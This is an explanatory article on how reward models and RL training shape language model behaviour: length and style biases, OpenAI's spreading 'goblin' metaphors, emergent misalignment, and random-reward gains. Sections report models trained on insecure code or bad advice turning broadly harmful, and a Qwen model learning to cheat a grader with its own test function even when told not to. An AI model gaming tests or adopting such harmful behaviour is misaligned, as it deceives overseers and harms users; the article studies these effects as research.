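Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. They had a Llama model write three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one, a right one of about the same length, and a padded version of the right one. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the others under 190. An unbiased reward model should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right one is padded.

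The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it often chose the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models chose the right answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think these efforts can overcorrect. The newer models still have a length bias, because they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long right one.

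They also found that reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they calculated how likely the text was under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. A high result means the text is more typical of that model than of the others. They repeated this for all ten language models and compared the results with the rewards. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. By the usual rule of squaring the correlation, style would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the responses ranked in those cases.

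A reward model with such a preference could train one company's model to sound like another's. However, unlike the mathematics test, this test did not hold content fixed. Text typical of a stronger model may also be better, so part of the correlation could reflect quality.

### When longer answers are better

A recipe needs quantities and steps, so a reward model should prefer an answer that includes them, even if it is longer. A correlation between length and reward is therefore not enough to show a bias. The mathematics test avoids this problem by padding an answer that was already complete. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use people's choices as the standard. People preferred the longer version in a third of the pairs, so the reward models should prefer it in those same pairs.

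Combining answers to different prompts can also create a correlation between length and reward when the reward model has no length bias. Suppose good recipes are 300 words long and earn a reward of 2, while good answers about capital cities are 5 words long and earn 1. Reward then rises with length across the whole collection, although the reward model may not favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

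In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how a correction that ignores this can go wrong. They applied a published correction to the same five reward models. Across a collection of general requests, the average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. When one of the corrected reward models picked the best of several answers to these problems, its accuracy was 3.6 points lower than without the correction.

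Fein and colleagues had more success with a correction inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activations for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model calculated a reward. Among answers to the same request, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the model's accuracy in picking the best answer rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

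A fixed penalty per token is riskier where raters have good reason to prefer longer answers, because it penalises a necessary step as much as an idle phrase of the same length. Suppose a 50-token explanation adds 1.5 to an answer's reward, and the developers subtract 4 for every 100 tokens. The penalty for the explanation is 2, which is more than the 1.5 it adds, so training would remove it.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

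Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty in training. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a current reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four copies of the model at each penalty level.

| Measure | No charge | Charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
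| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. They argue that correcting for one feature can redirect the pressure to score well to another feature that the reward model also favours.

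A penalty that applies only to length could plausibly also make a model much less likely to express doubt. Fein and colleagues found that when a right answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", reward models picked it over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a phrase takes ten tokens and lowers the reward by 0.1. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of leaving it out by e^0.5, or about 1.6. A length penalty of 4 per 100 tokens lowers the reward by another 0.4, which raises the factor to e^2.5, or about 12.

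The model may have lost accuracy simply because it wrote less before settling on an answer, regardless of how confident it sounded. Asking the original model for equally short answers would help to test this. If its accuracy also fell to about 41%, brevity alone would explain the loss. The rise in stated confidence was also small, and the result comes from one small language model and one reward model.

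In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Training models with a length penalty did not significantly change their sycophancy, even though favouring shorter replies might have been expected to increase it. A correlation between two features suggests how training on one could affect the other, but training may not have that effect.

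Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed collection of responses can distinguish a successful correction from substitution, even if the test includes each response's true quality. This is because the outcome depends on the reference model as well as the reward. If a reference model's short answers are as careful as its long ones, a length penalty may only shorten its output. If its short answers are mostly overconfident, the same penalty makes it overconfident. A test on other models' responses gives the same result in both cases.

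Developers therefore have to use the corrected reward to train a model or select among its responses, and then measure other features as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of the five the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Another twelve reported better quality after training or selection but did not measure enough other features. The review shows that researchers seldom check for substitution, but it does not estimate how often substitution happens.

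## Goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models, and why a narrow reward spreads

OpenAI's models from late 2025 and early 2026 had a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. One user quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* joked that GPT-5.5 "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'". OpenAI searched its training records and published an explanation, whereas outsiders have had to guess why commercial models overuse words such as "delve". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that applied only when a prompt told the model to be nerdy. The habit also appeared without that prompt, which is harder to explain.

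### Counting goblins

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's output asked for both to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

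OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the 175% rise could be, for example, from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses, which few users would notice. The figure comes from comparing two periods, so a change in what users asked about could have contributed. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case that model only strengthened it.

The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures. A second analysis found that these were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses.

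Part of this difference comes from the prompt, as OpenAI accepts. The personality was a system prompt that told the model to be a playful mentor and to enjoy the world's strangeness. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. The ratio therefore does not measure how much training contributed.

OpenAI argued that a general trend in internet text would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly. But its concentration in Nerdy responses is only weak evidence against pretraining as a source, because a request for playful language could bring out creature metaphors regardless of where the model had learned them.

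### What the reward audit found

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the rollouts with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This shows that training gave the model an incentive to mention goblins. Comparing responses to the same task also avoids the misleading correlations that can come from combining different prompts, as happened with length. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference, and the 76.2% counts small and large gaps equally. With β at 0.05, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a goblin mention by 1.2 at the optimum, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 7.4.

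The audit also does not show that the word itself raised the reward, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. The covariance result from the first section explains the increase in either case, but the right way to repair the reward depends on which is true. If the reward favours whimsical images in general, discouraging "goblin" could lead the model to mention another creature instead, much as "Hemlock" became a common name in stories after researchers banned the usual ones.

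One way to find out would be to replace "goblin" with "glitch" in otherwise identical responses and score them again. OpenAI does not report such a test. It did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, which suggests that the reward favoured more than two words. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

### The same growth with and without the prompt

OpenAI next measured how often the words appeared as training progressed, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The invented figures below show how mentions can be concentrated under one prompt and still spread to the others.

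| | Start of training | End of training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 0.78% | 3.9% | 5 times |
| Without it | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 times |

The prompt multiplies the rate by 78 at both points, and training multiplies it by 5 with either prompt. This is what one would expect if training had added the same amount to the score for "goblin" whatever the prompt. For a rare word, adding ln 5 (about 1.6) to its score makes it roughly five times as likely. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when asked to be nerdy, the second row would have stayed at 0.01%.

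OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other conditions. The parallel growth supports this, but it could have another cause. A model usually trains on several rewards in the same run. If another reward, perhaps one for friendliness, also favoured creature metaphors, the rate without the Nerdy prompt would have risen without any transfer. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model, changing only the Nerdy reward. It reports no such run, and it has not released the reward, the rollouts or the data behind its charts.

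Kim and Choi (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train pairs of identical copies of small Llama and Qwen models to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. Each copy's lists were scored by a judge model that had been made to prefer one animal, such as elephants, with a different animal for each copy in a pair. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names. After 80 updates, they measured how likely each copy was to name either animal as its favourite.

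In 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the copies' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges, in two combinations, the effect disappeared. So a reward on one task can change a model's answers on another, even when the rewarded text seems unrelated to those answers. But the effects were small. A shift of 0.035 on Kim and Choi's scale changes the relative likelihood of the two names by about 7%, and in several combinations the models' actual answers did not measurably change.

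### From one model's rollouts to the next model's examples

A habit can also pass from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style favours some responses that happen to contain a verbal tic. The tic becomes more common in rollouts, and OpenAI uses some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on them already uses the tic more often when reinforcement learning begins, so the reward has more to amplify.

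Whether such a loop runs away depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of the examples that the previous model wrote, and let m be the factor by which reinforcement learning multiplies the word's rate. If the previous model used the word at a rate p, the other examples use it at a rate p₀, and fine-tuning reproduces the rate in the examples, then

rate in the new model = m · (s·p + (1 − s)·p₀)

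Suppose p₀ is 1 in 10,000 responses, m is 3, and the first model's examples contain no rollouts from an earlier model. The table gives the rate per 10,000 responses after reinforcement learning.

| Share of examples from the previous model | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 17.3 |

The rate levels off at 6 when the share is 20%, but at 50% it keeps growing for as long as the word is rare, because m·s is greater than 1. Removing the reward may not be enough to undo the increase. If developers remove it after the third model in the second row, setting m to 1, the formula still gives a rate of 5.8 for the fourth, because half of that model's examples come from a model that overuses the word. Filtering the word out of those examples would lower the rate immediately.

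OpenAI has not published its own values for s or m. It searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This makes the loop plausible, but OpenAI does not say how many examples there were, which models wrote them, or how many were on topics where those words would be expected.

### The return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. This could have happened without any change to the weights. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned only as often as everyone else did, the overall rate of goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

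OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4. This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's account that the habit no longer needed the prompt that had first encouraged it. It does not show how GPT-5.5 acquired the habit, which could have come from the fine-tuning examples, or from the Nerdy reward if that was still part of the model's training.

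When employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction banning talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the request. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Such an instruction can hide a learned tendency but does not remove it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone can compare GPT-5.5's output with and without it.

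A search for reports on OpenAI's later models found no mention of goblins. This is only weak evidence that the fixes worked, because users may have stopped remarking on the goblin metaphors.

### Why a reward affects prompts it never applied to

The formula for the optimum in the first section predicts that goblin metaphors will not spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. It sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, according to the rewards for responses to that prompt. If goblin metaphors receive no extra reward without the Nerdy prompt, they should be as common there as in the reference model, because any change would increase the KL penalty without increasing the reward.

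But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Suppose that training takes a small step of size η on a response y to a prompt x, and that this response has an advantage A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by

η · A · (∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′))

Each gradient ∇ is a list with one number per weight, which shows how a small increase in that weight affects the response's log-probability. The dot between the gradients means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is large when the same weights matter for both responses. So if the weights that make "goblin" likely in a nerdy answer also make it likely in an ordinary one, rewarding the word in nerdy answers makes it more likely in ordinary ones too. Kim and Choi use an expression of this form to explain how a judge's preference reaches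 their models.

The network could avoid this by mainly changing weights that affect its output only when the Nerdy prompt is present. Both solutions would earn the same Nerdy reward, just as running to the right and running to the coin earned the same reward in the game from the first section. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. Researchers have studied this most closely in models they trained to give harmful answers.

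### Insecure code and bad medical advice

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

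Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce harmful answers, so training on code was not enough by itself. Fine-tuning on insecure code that was presented as educational did not produce them either. Without the educational purpose, the flaws in the code suggested an assistant that harms its users. A plausible reading is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

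In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update, Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked why models learn a general behaviour when the training data requires only a narrow one. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice in answer to about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

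They first tried to prevent this by adding good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. They had to cut the bad advice to a twelfth of the data to eliminate the misaligned answers to general questions, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A better method was to add a penalty, during training on the bad medical advice, for KL divergence from the original model on questions about other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So the network can learn the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training did not produce it.

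With a weaker penalty, some models seemed to have learned only the narrow behaviour, but they became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made. These models had also learned the general behaviour, though too weakly to affect their answers.

### Measuring the preference for the general solution

The researchers compared the narrow and general solutions in three setups. In the simplest, they trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations in one layer. In the other two, they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. One used a rank-1 correction, the simplest LoRA allows, and the other used a more flexible rank-32 correction.

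The researchers first measured efficiency, meaning how low a loss a solution reaches for its size. The size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the learned numbers. To compare solutions of equal size, they multiplied each solution by a range of factors and recorded its loss on the medical training data. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one did. With each at its best norm, the general solution had the lower loss.

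They then tested stability by adding noise to the learned numbers:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here x is the original solution, y is random noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every level of noise in all three setups. When the researchers took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, the models went back to being generally misaligned.

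A model that gives bad advice about everything also has a lower loss on the medical examples than one that gives bad advice only about medicine. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and any failure to do so raises its loss sharply. Suppose the general model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model recognises 95% of the questions and gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 on those, but only 0.001 on the rest. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is also higher, at 0.83, because very low probabilities add a lot to a logarithmic loss.

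One commenter objected that a capable model can easily tell whether a question is medical, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming misaligned about everything. The researchers presented their explanation as a possibility they had not yet tested. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so learning to follow that instruction everywhere might be easier than learning when to follow it.

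The general solution's lower loss is partly a result of the method. The narrow solution had to satisfy the penalty as well as fit the medical data, so if both training runs found their best solutions, the unrestricted run could not have had the higher loss on that data. The noise test and the return to general misalignment are more informative, because the restriction does not obviously guarantee either result. They show that, in this model, training on the medical data alone leads away from the narrow solution.

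Turner, Soligo and colleagues did get narrow models without the penalty by training repeatedly on a handful of examples (about four for the rank 1 correction, and 15 to 25 for the rank 32 one). But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule, hoping that some runs would settle on a different solution. They found no strong case of a run that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned on general questions. They could also use the model's activations from before the narrow training to predict which questions would produce misaligned answers. The behaviour therefore spread unevenly, depending on what the model had already learned.

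The size and permanence of the effect are uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge model and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. It also says the reason for the broad generalisation is still contested.

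### Training small models to mention goblins

Results about harmful assistants may not apply to goblins, because a harmful assistant is a broad character and a goblin is a detail of style. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested goblins directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They had a small Qwen model answer thousands of ordinary requests and include a goblin in every response. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these responses, each with a different system prompt, and counted the goblins each copy produced under its training prompt and under other prompts.

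When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others, and Llama in 60.1% and 50.5%, respectively. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed almost entirely within that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

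This is the opposite of what OpenAI reported, but an earlier stage of training could change the result. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained some copies to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained them to do so under a specific one. The table gives the share of responses with goblins, averaged over three specific prompts.

| Training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
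|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was already present after the first stage. The second stage added 21.6 points to the rate under other prompts, even though all its examples used the specific prompt. In a model without the habit, the same training produced only 0.4%. If this holds for larger models, the loop through fine-tuning data could both give the next model the habit, through examples that contain goblins in ordinary answers, and make a reward in one condition more likely to strengthen that habit everywhere.

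Zhao and colleagues suggest that these differences arise because a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour in other roles. Training under a prompt close to the default would change this shared persona, while training under a very different prompt would change something more specific to that prompt. To measure closeness, they averaged a model's activations over 10,000 web texts after each system prompt and compared the result with the average for no system prompt. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to be narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

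They also tried to make a habit spread by first training a model to respond under the playful-mentor prompt as it would without a prompt. This reduced the prompt's measured distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained the model to exploit faulty tests in programming tasks, the habit spread fully to other prompts, and the difference in rates fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. For goblins, the difference fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3. Distance from the default persona therefore explains much less about goblins than about some other habits.

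All these goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat by supplying its own test function. They trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. Before this training, the model never cheated. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. In this experiment, behaviour rewarded under one prompt did spread to others, as OpenAI found with goblins. However, cheating earned the highest possible reward and the model could cheat in the same way under every prompt, whereas a goblin probably made only a small difference to the Nerdy reward.

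A remedy similar to the one in the medical experiment worked for both habits. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's responses when there was no system prompt. When Qwen was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the share of responses mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt rose slightly. In the programming task, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, probably by keeping the model from discovering the trick. An ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt also prevented cheating, but it removed most of the improvement in correct solutions.

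### How much of this applies to the goblins

The Nerdy prompt might also have affected what the model learned, because when a training prompt asks for a behaviour, the model may learn to show it mainly under similar prompts. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then rarely gave misaligned answers without a system prompt, but it gave them readily when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told "You write insecure code".

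Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), includes a test with harmless traits. The researchers trained a model to give playful, brief responses, using a prompt that asked for brevity. When later given neutral prompts, the model was almost as playful as it would have been after neutral training, but it kept very little of the brevity.

By analogy, the Nerdy prompt could have kept the playfulness from spreading without stopping the goblins, since it asked for playful language but the part that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. This would fit OpenAI's findings well, but in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the habit hardly spread even though the playful-mentor prompt didn't mention goblins either. The idea needs to be tested by training two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one with a prompt that asks for creature metaphors and the other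 with a prompt that asks only for playfulness.

Shared weights probably allowed the goblin metaphors to spread, because the reward applied only to Nerdy responses and the rate rose elsewhere in the same proportion. This assumes that no other reward favoured them. It is much less certain that "goblins anywhere" was the easier solution in the sense that Turner, Soligo and colleagues measured. They studied supervised training on harmful advice, where nothing in the ordinary training data discouraged the general behaviour. OpenAI's training presumably included many responses without the Nerdy prompt, and the rewards for those responses could have discouraged goblins, encouraged them or made no difference.

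A similar measurement for goblins would require training two models on the Nerdy reward, with one also penalised for mentioning creatures under other prompts. If the penalised model earned a lower reward at equal parameter norm, lost more reward when noise was added, and began mentioning goblins everywhere after the penalty was removed, the same inductive bias would be a good explanation. If it still mentioned goblins only in nerdy conversations after the penalty was removed, the spread in OpenAI's models would more likely have come from another reward or from the examples that earlier models had written.

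## Reinforcement learning with random rewards

OpenAI's Nerdy reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins, so training could amplify that preference. A random reward favours no kind of response, so if training on it changes a model consistently in one direction, the cause must be the model's earlier training or the algorithm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems, and random rewards raised one model's accuracy by 21.4 percentage points.

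### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps. They used GRPO, which compares each rollout with others for the same question, and left out the KL penalty. They tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training. The runs differed in what earned a reward of 1.

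| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The original model's most common answer, on questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

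Unlike the random reward, the incorrect reward still carried some information. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them may have been largely sound. The random reward's success can't be explained simply by most of the rewarded answers being right, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too.

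The probability of a reward had little effect on the eventual gain, which was 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 rollouts contain any reward, and the other groups leave the weights unchanged.

Other model families mostly did not show these gains. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally stayed the same or got worse with random, incorrect or format rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The algorithm was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models.

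### Mathematics written as code

Before this training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. In one example, it wrote code for the distance between two points, made up the output "10.816653826391969" itself, and went on to the right answer, 3√13. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0%. (The paper gives other figures for the latter elsewhere, but 28.0% is the one that fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

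Random rewards gradually raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If each kind of solution had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, just under half of the gain. When the gain is counted by question, 58.3% of it, averaged over the rewards, came from questions on which the model had switched from words to code.

To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they gave the format reward only to solutions without Python, and it no longer improved accuracy. But under the same restriction, rewarding incorrect answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500 by as much as before, so code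 cannot be the only useful habit that training strengthened. The researchers mention less repetition as another.

### How clipping can favour likely tokens

A random reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so updates that raise a token's probability should, on average, cancel those that lower it. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping upsets this balance. The training program generates a batch of rollouts and then updates the weights several times on that batch, eight times in this experiment. Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change before the next batch. It depends on the ratio

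R = token's current probability / its probability at the start of the batch

With their setting, a positive advantage has no further effect once R exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage has none once R is below 0.8. The table shows the effects that remain when rewards are random.

| Ratio R | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token | No effect | Up |
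| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the token | Lowers the token | None |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Lowers the token | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back towards its starting value, whether it has risen or fallen. But a probability cannot exceed 100%, so the downward pull never applies to a token that starts at 85%, for which R would pass 1.2 only at 102%. For a token that starts at 2%, it applies above 2.4%. So clipping limits how far unlikely tokens can rise in one batch, but not likely ones. Shao and colleagues conclude that training shifts probability towards what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

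The lower limit protects unlikely tokens too, so this example doesn't prove the conclusion. If a token falls from 2% to 1.5%, the average update raises it again. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random rewards to study the two limits separately, and finds that the upper limit makes a model's output less varied and the lower limit makes it more so. Clipping therefore concentrates probability only if the upper limit has the larger effect. It apparently did in the runs by Shao and colleagues, where the average token probability rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

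The researchers removed clipping in three ways. One switched it off in the program, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch received only one update. That update happens while R is still exactly 1, so clipping never applies. Random rewards increased the use of code and raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps without it.

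This is reasonable evidence that clipping causes the gains, but the runs with changed batch sizes also had an eighth as many updates, which could explain why their accuracy stayed fairly steady. When the researchers turned clipping off in the code, results varied greatly from run to run, and some runs reached high accuracy, so gains are possible without clipping. Random updates that cancel out on average across many runs may not cancel out in a single run, so a habit can become stronger or weaker by chance.

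In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on the clipping bias and argue that the bias provides no meaningful learning signal by itself. In their account, clipping makes the output less varied, which may or may not improve accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and training squares the odds of each. A right answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, but one that starts at 40% falls to 31%. A similar difference between models could explain why random rewards help some and not others. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its solutions, but was right only 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without it, so making it write code even more often would not help.

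### Were the test problems in the pretraining data?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for a rival explanation, that Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained the MATH-500 problems and their solutions (benchmark contamination). If so, random rewards would improve the model's recall of these answers rather than its mathematical ability. To test for contamination, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

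| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It probably could not have done this unless its training data included the problems.

The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, from an American school competition, are similar enough to compare. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, although each exam has only 30 problems, so a single problem accounts for 3.3 points.

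For a larger test on new problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, or 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others. Many answers had long decimals that the model rarely matched exactly, so the correct reward depended on how close the model's answer a was to the true answer b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

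The actual formula adds a small constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the correct answer is 100 earns about 0.75. With this reward, the model improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. When the researchers inverted the correct reward, performance collapsed.

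These results fit the contamination explanation but don't rule out others, because long arithmetic also differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Writing code may help little when the model can't run it and has to work out the result of ten operations itself. The code-writing habit that Shao and colleagues identified could therefore have stopped helping on these problems even if contamination played no part in the original gains. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better test. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions changed, which memorised answers alone cannot explain.

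Part of the gain may come from making up for a poorly chosen prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the question came in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They compare the papers' starting scores with standard evaluations, and argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

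### Clipping and memory together

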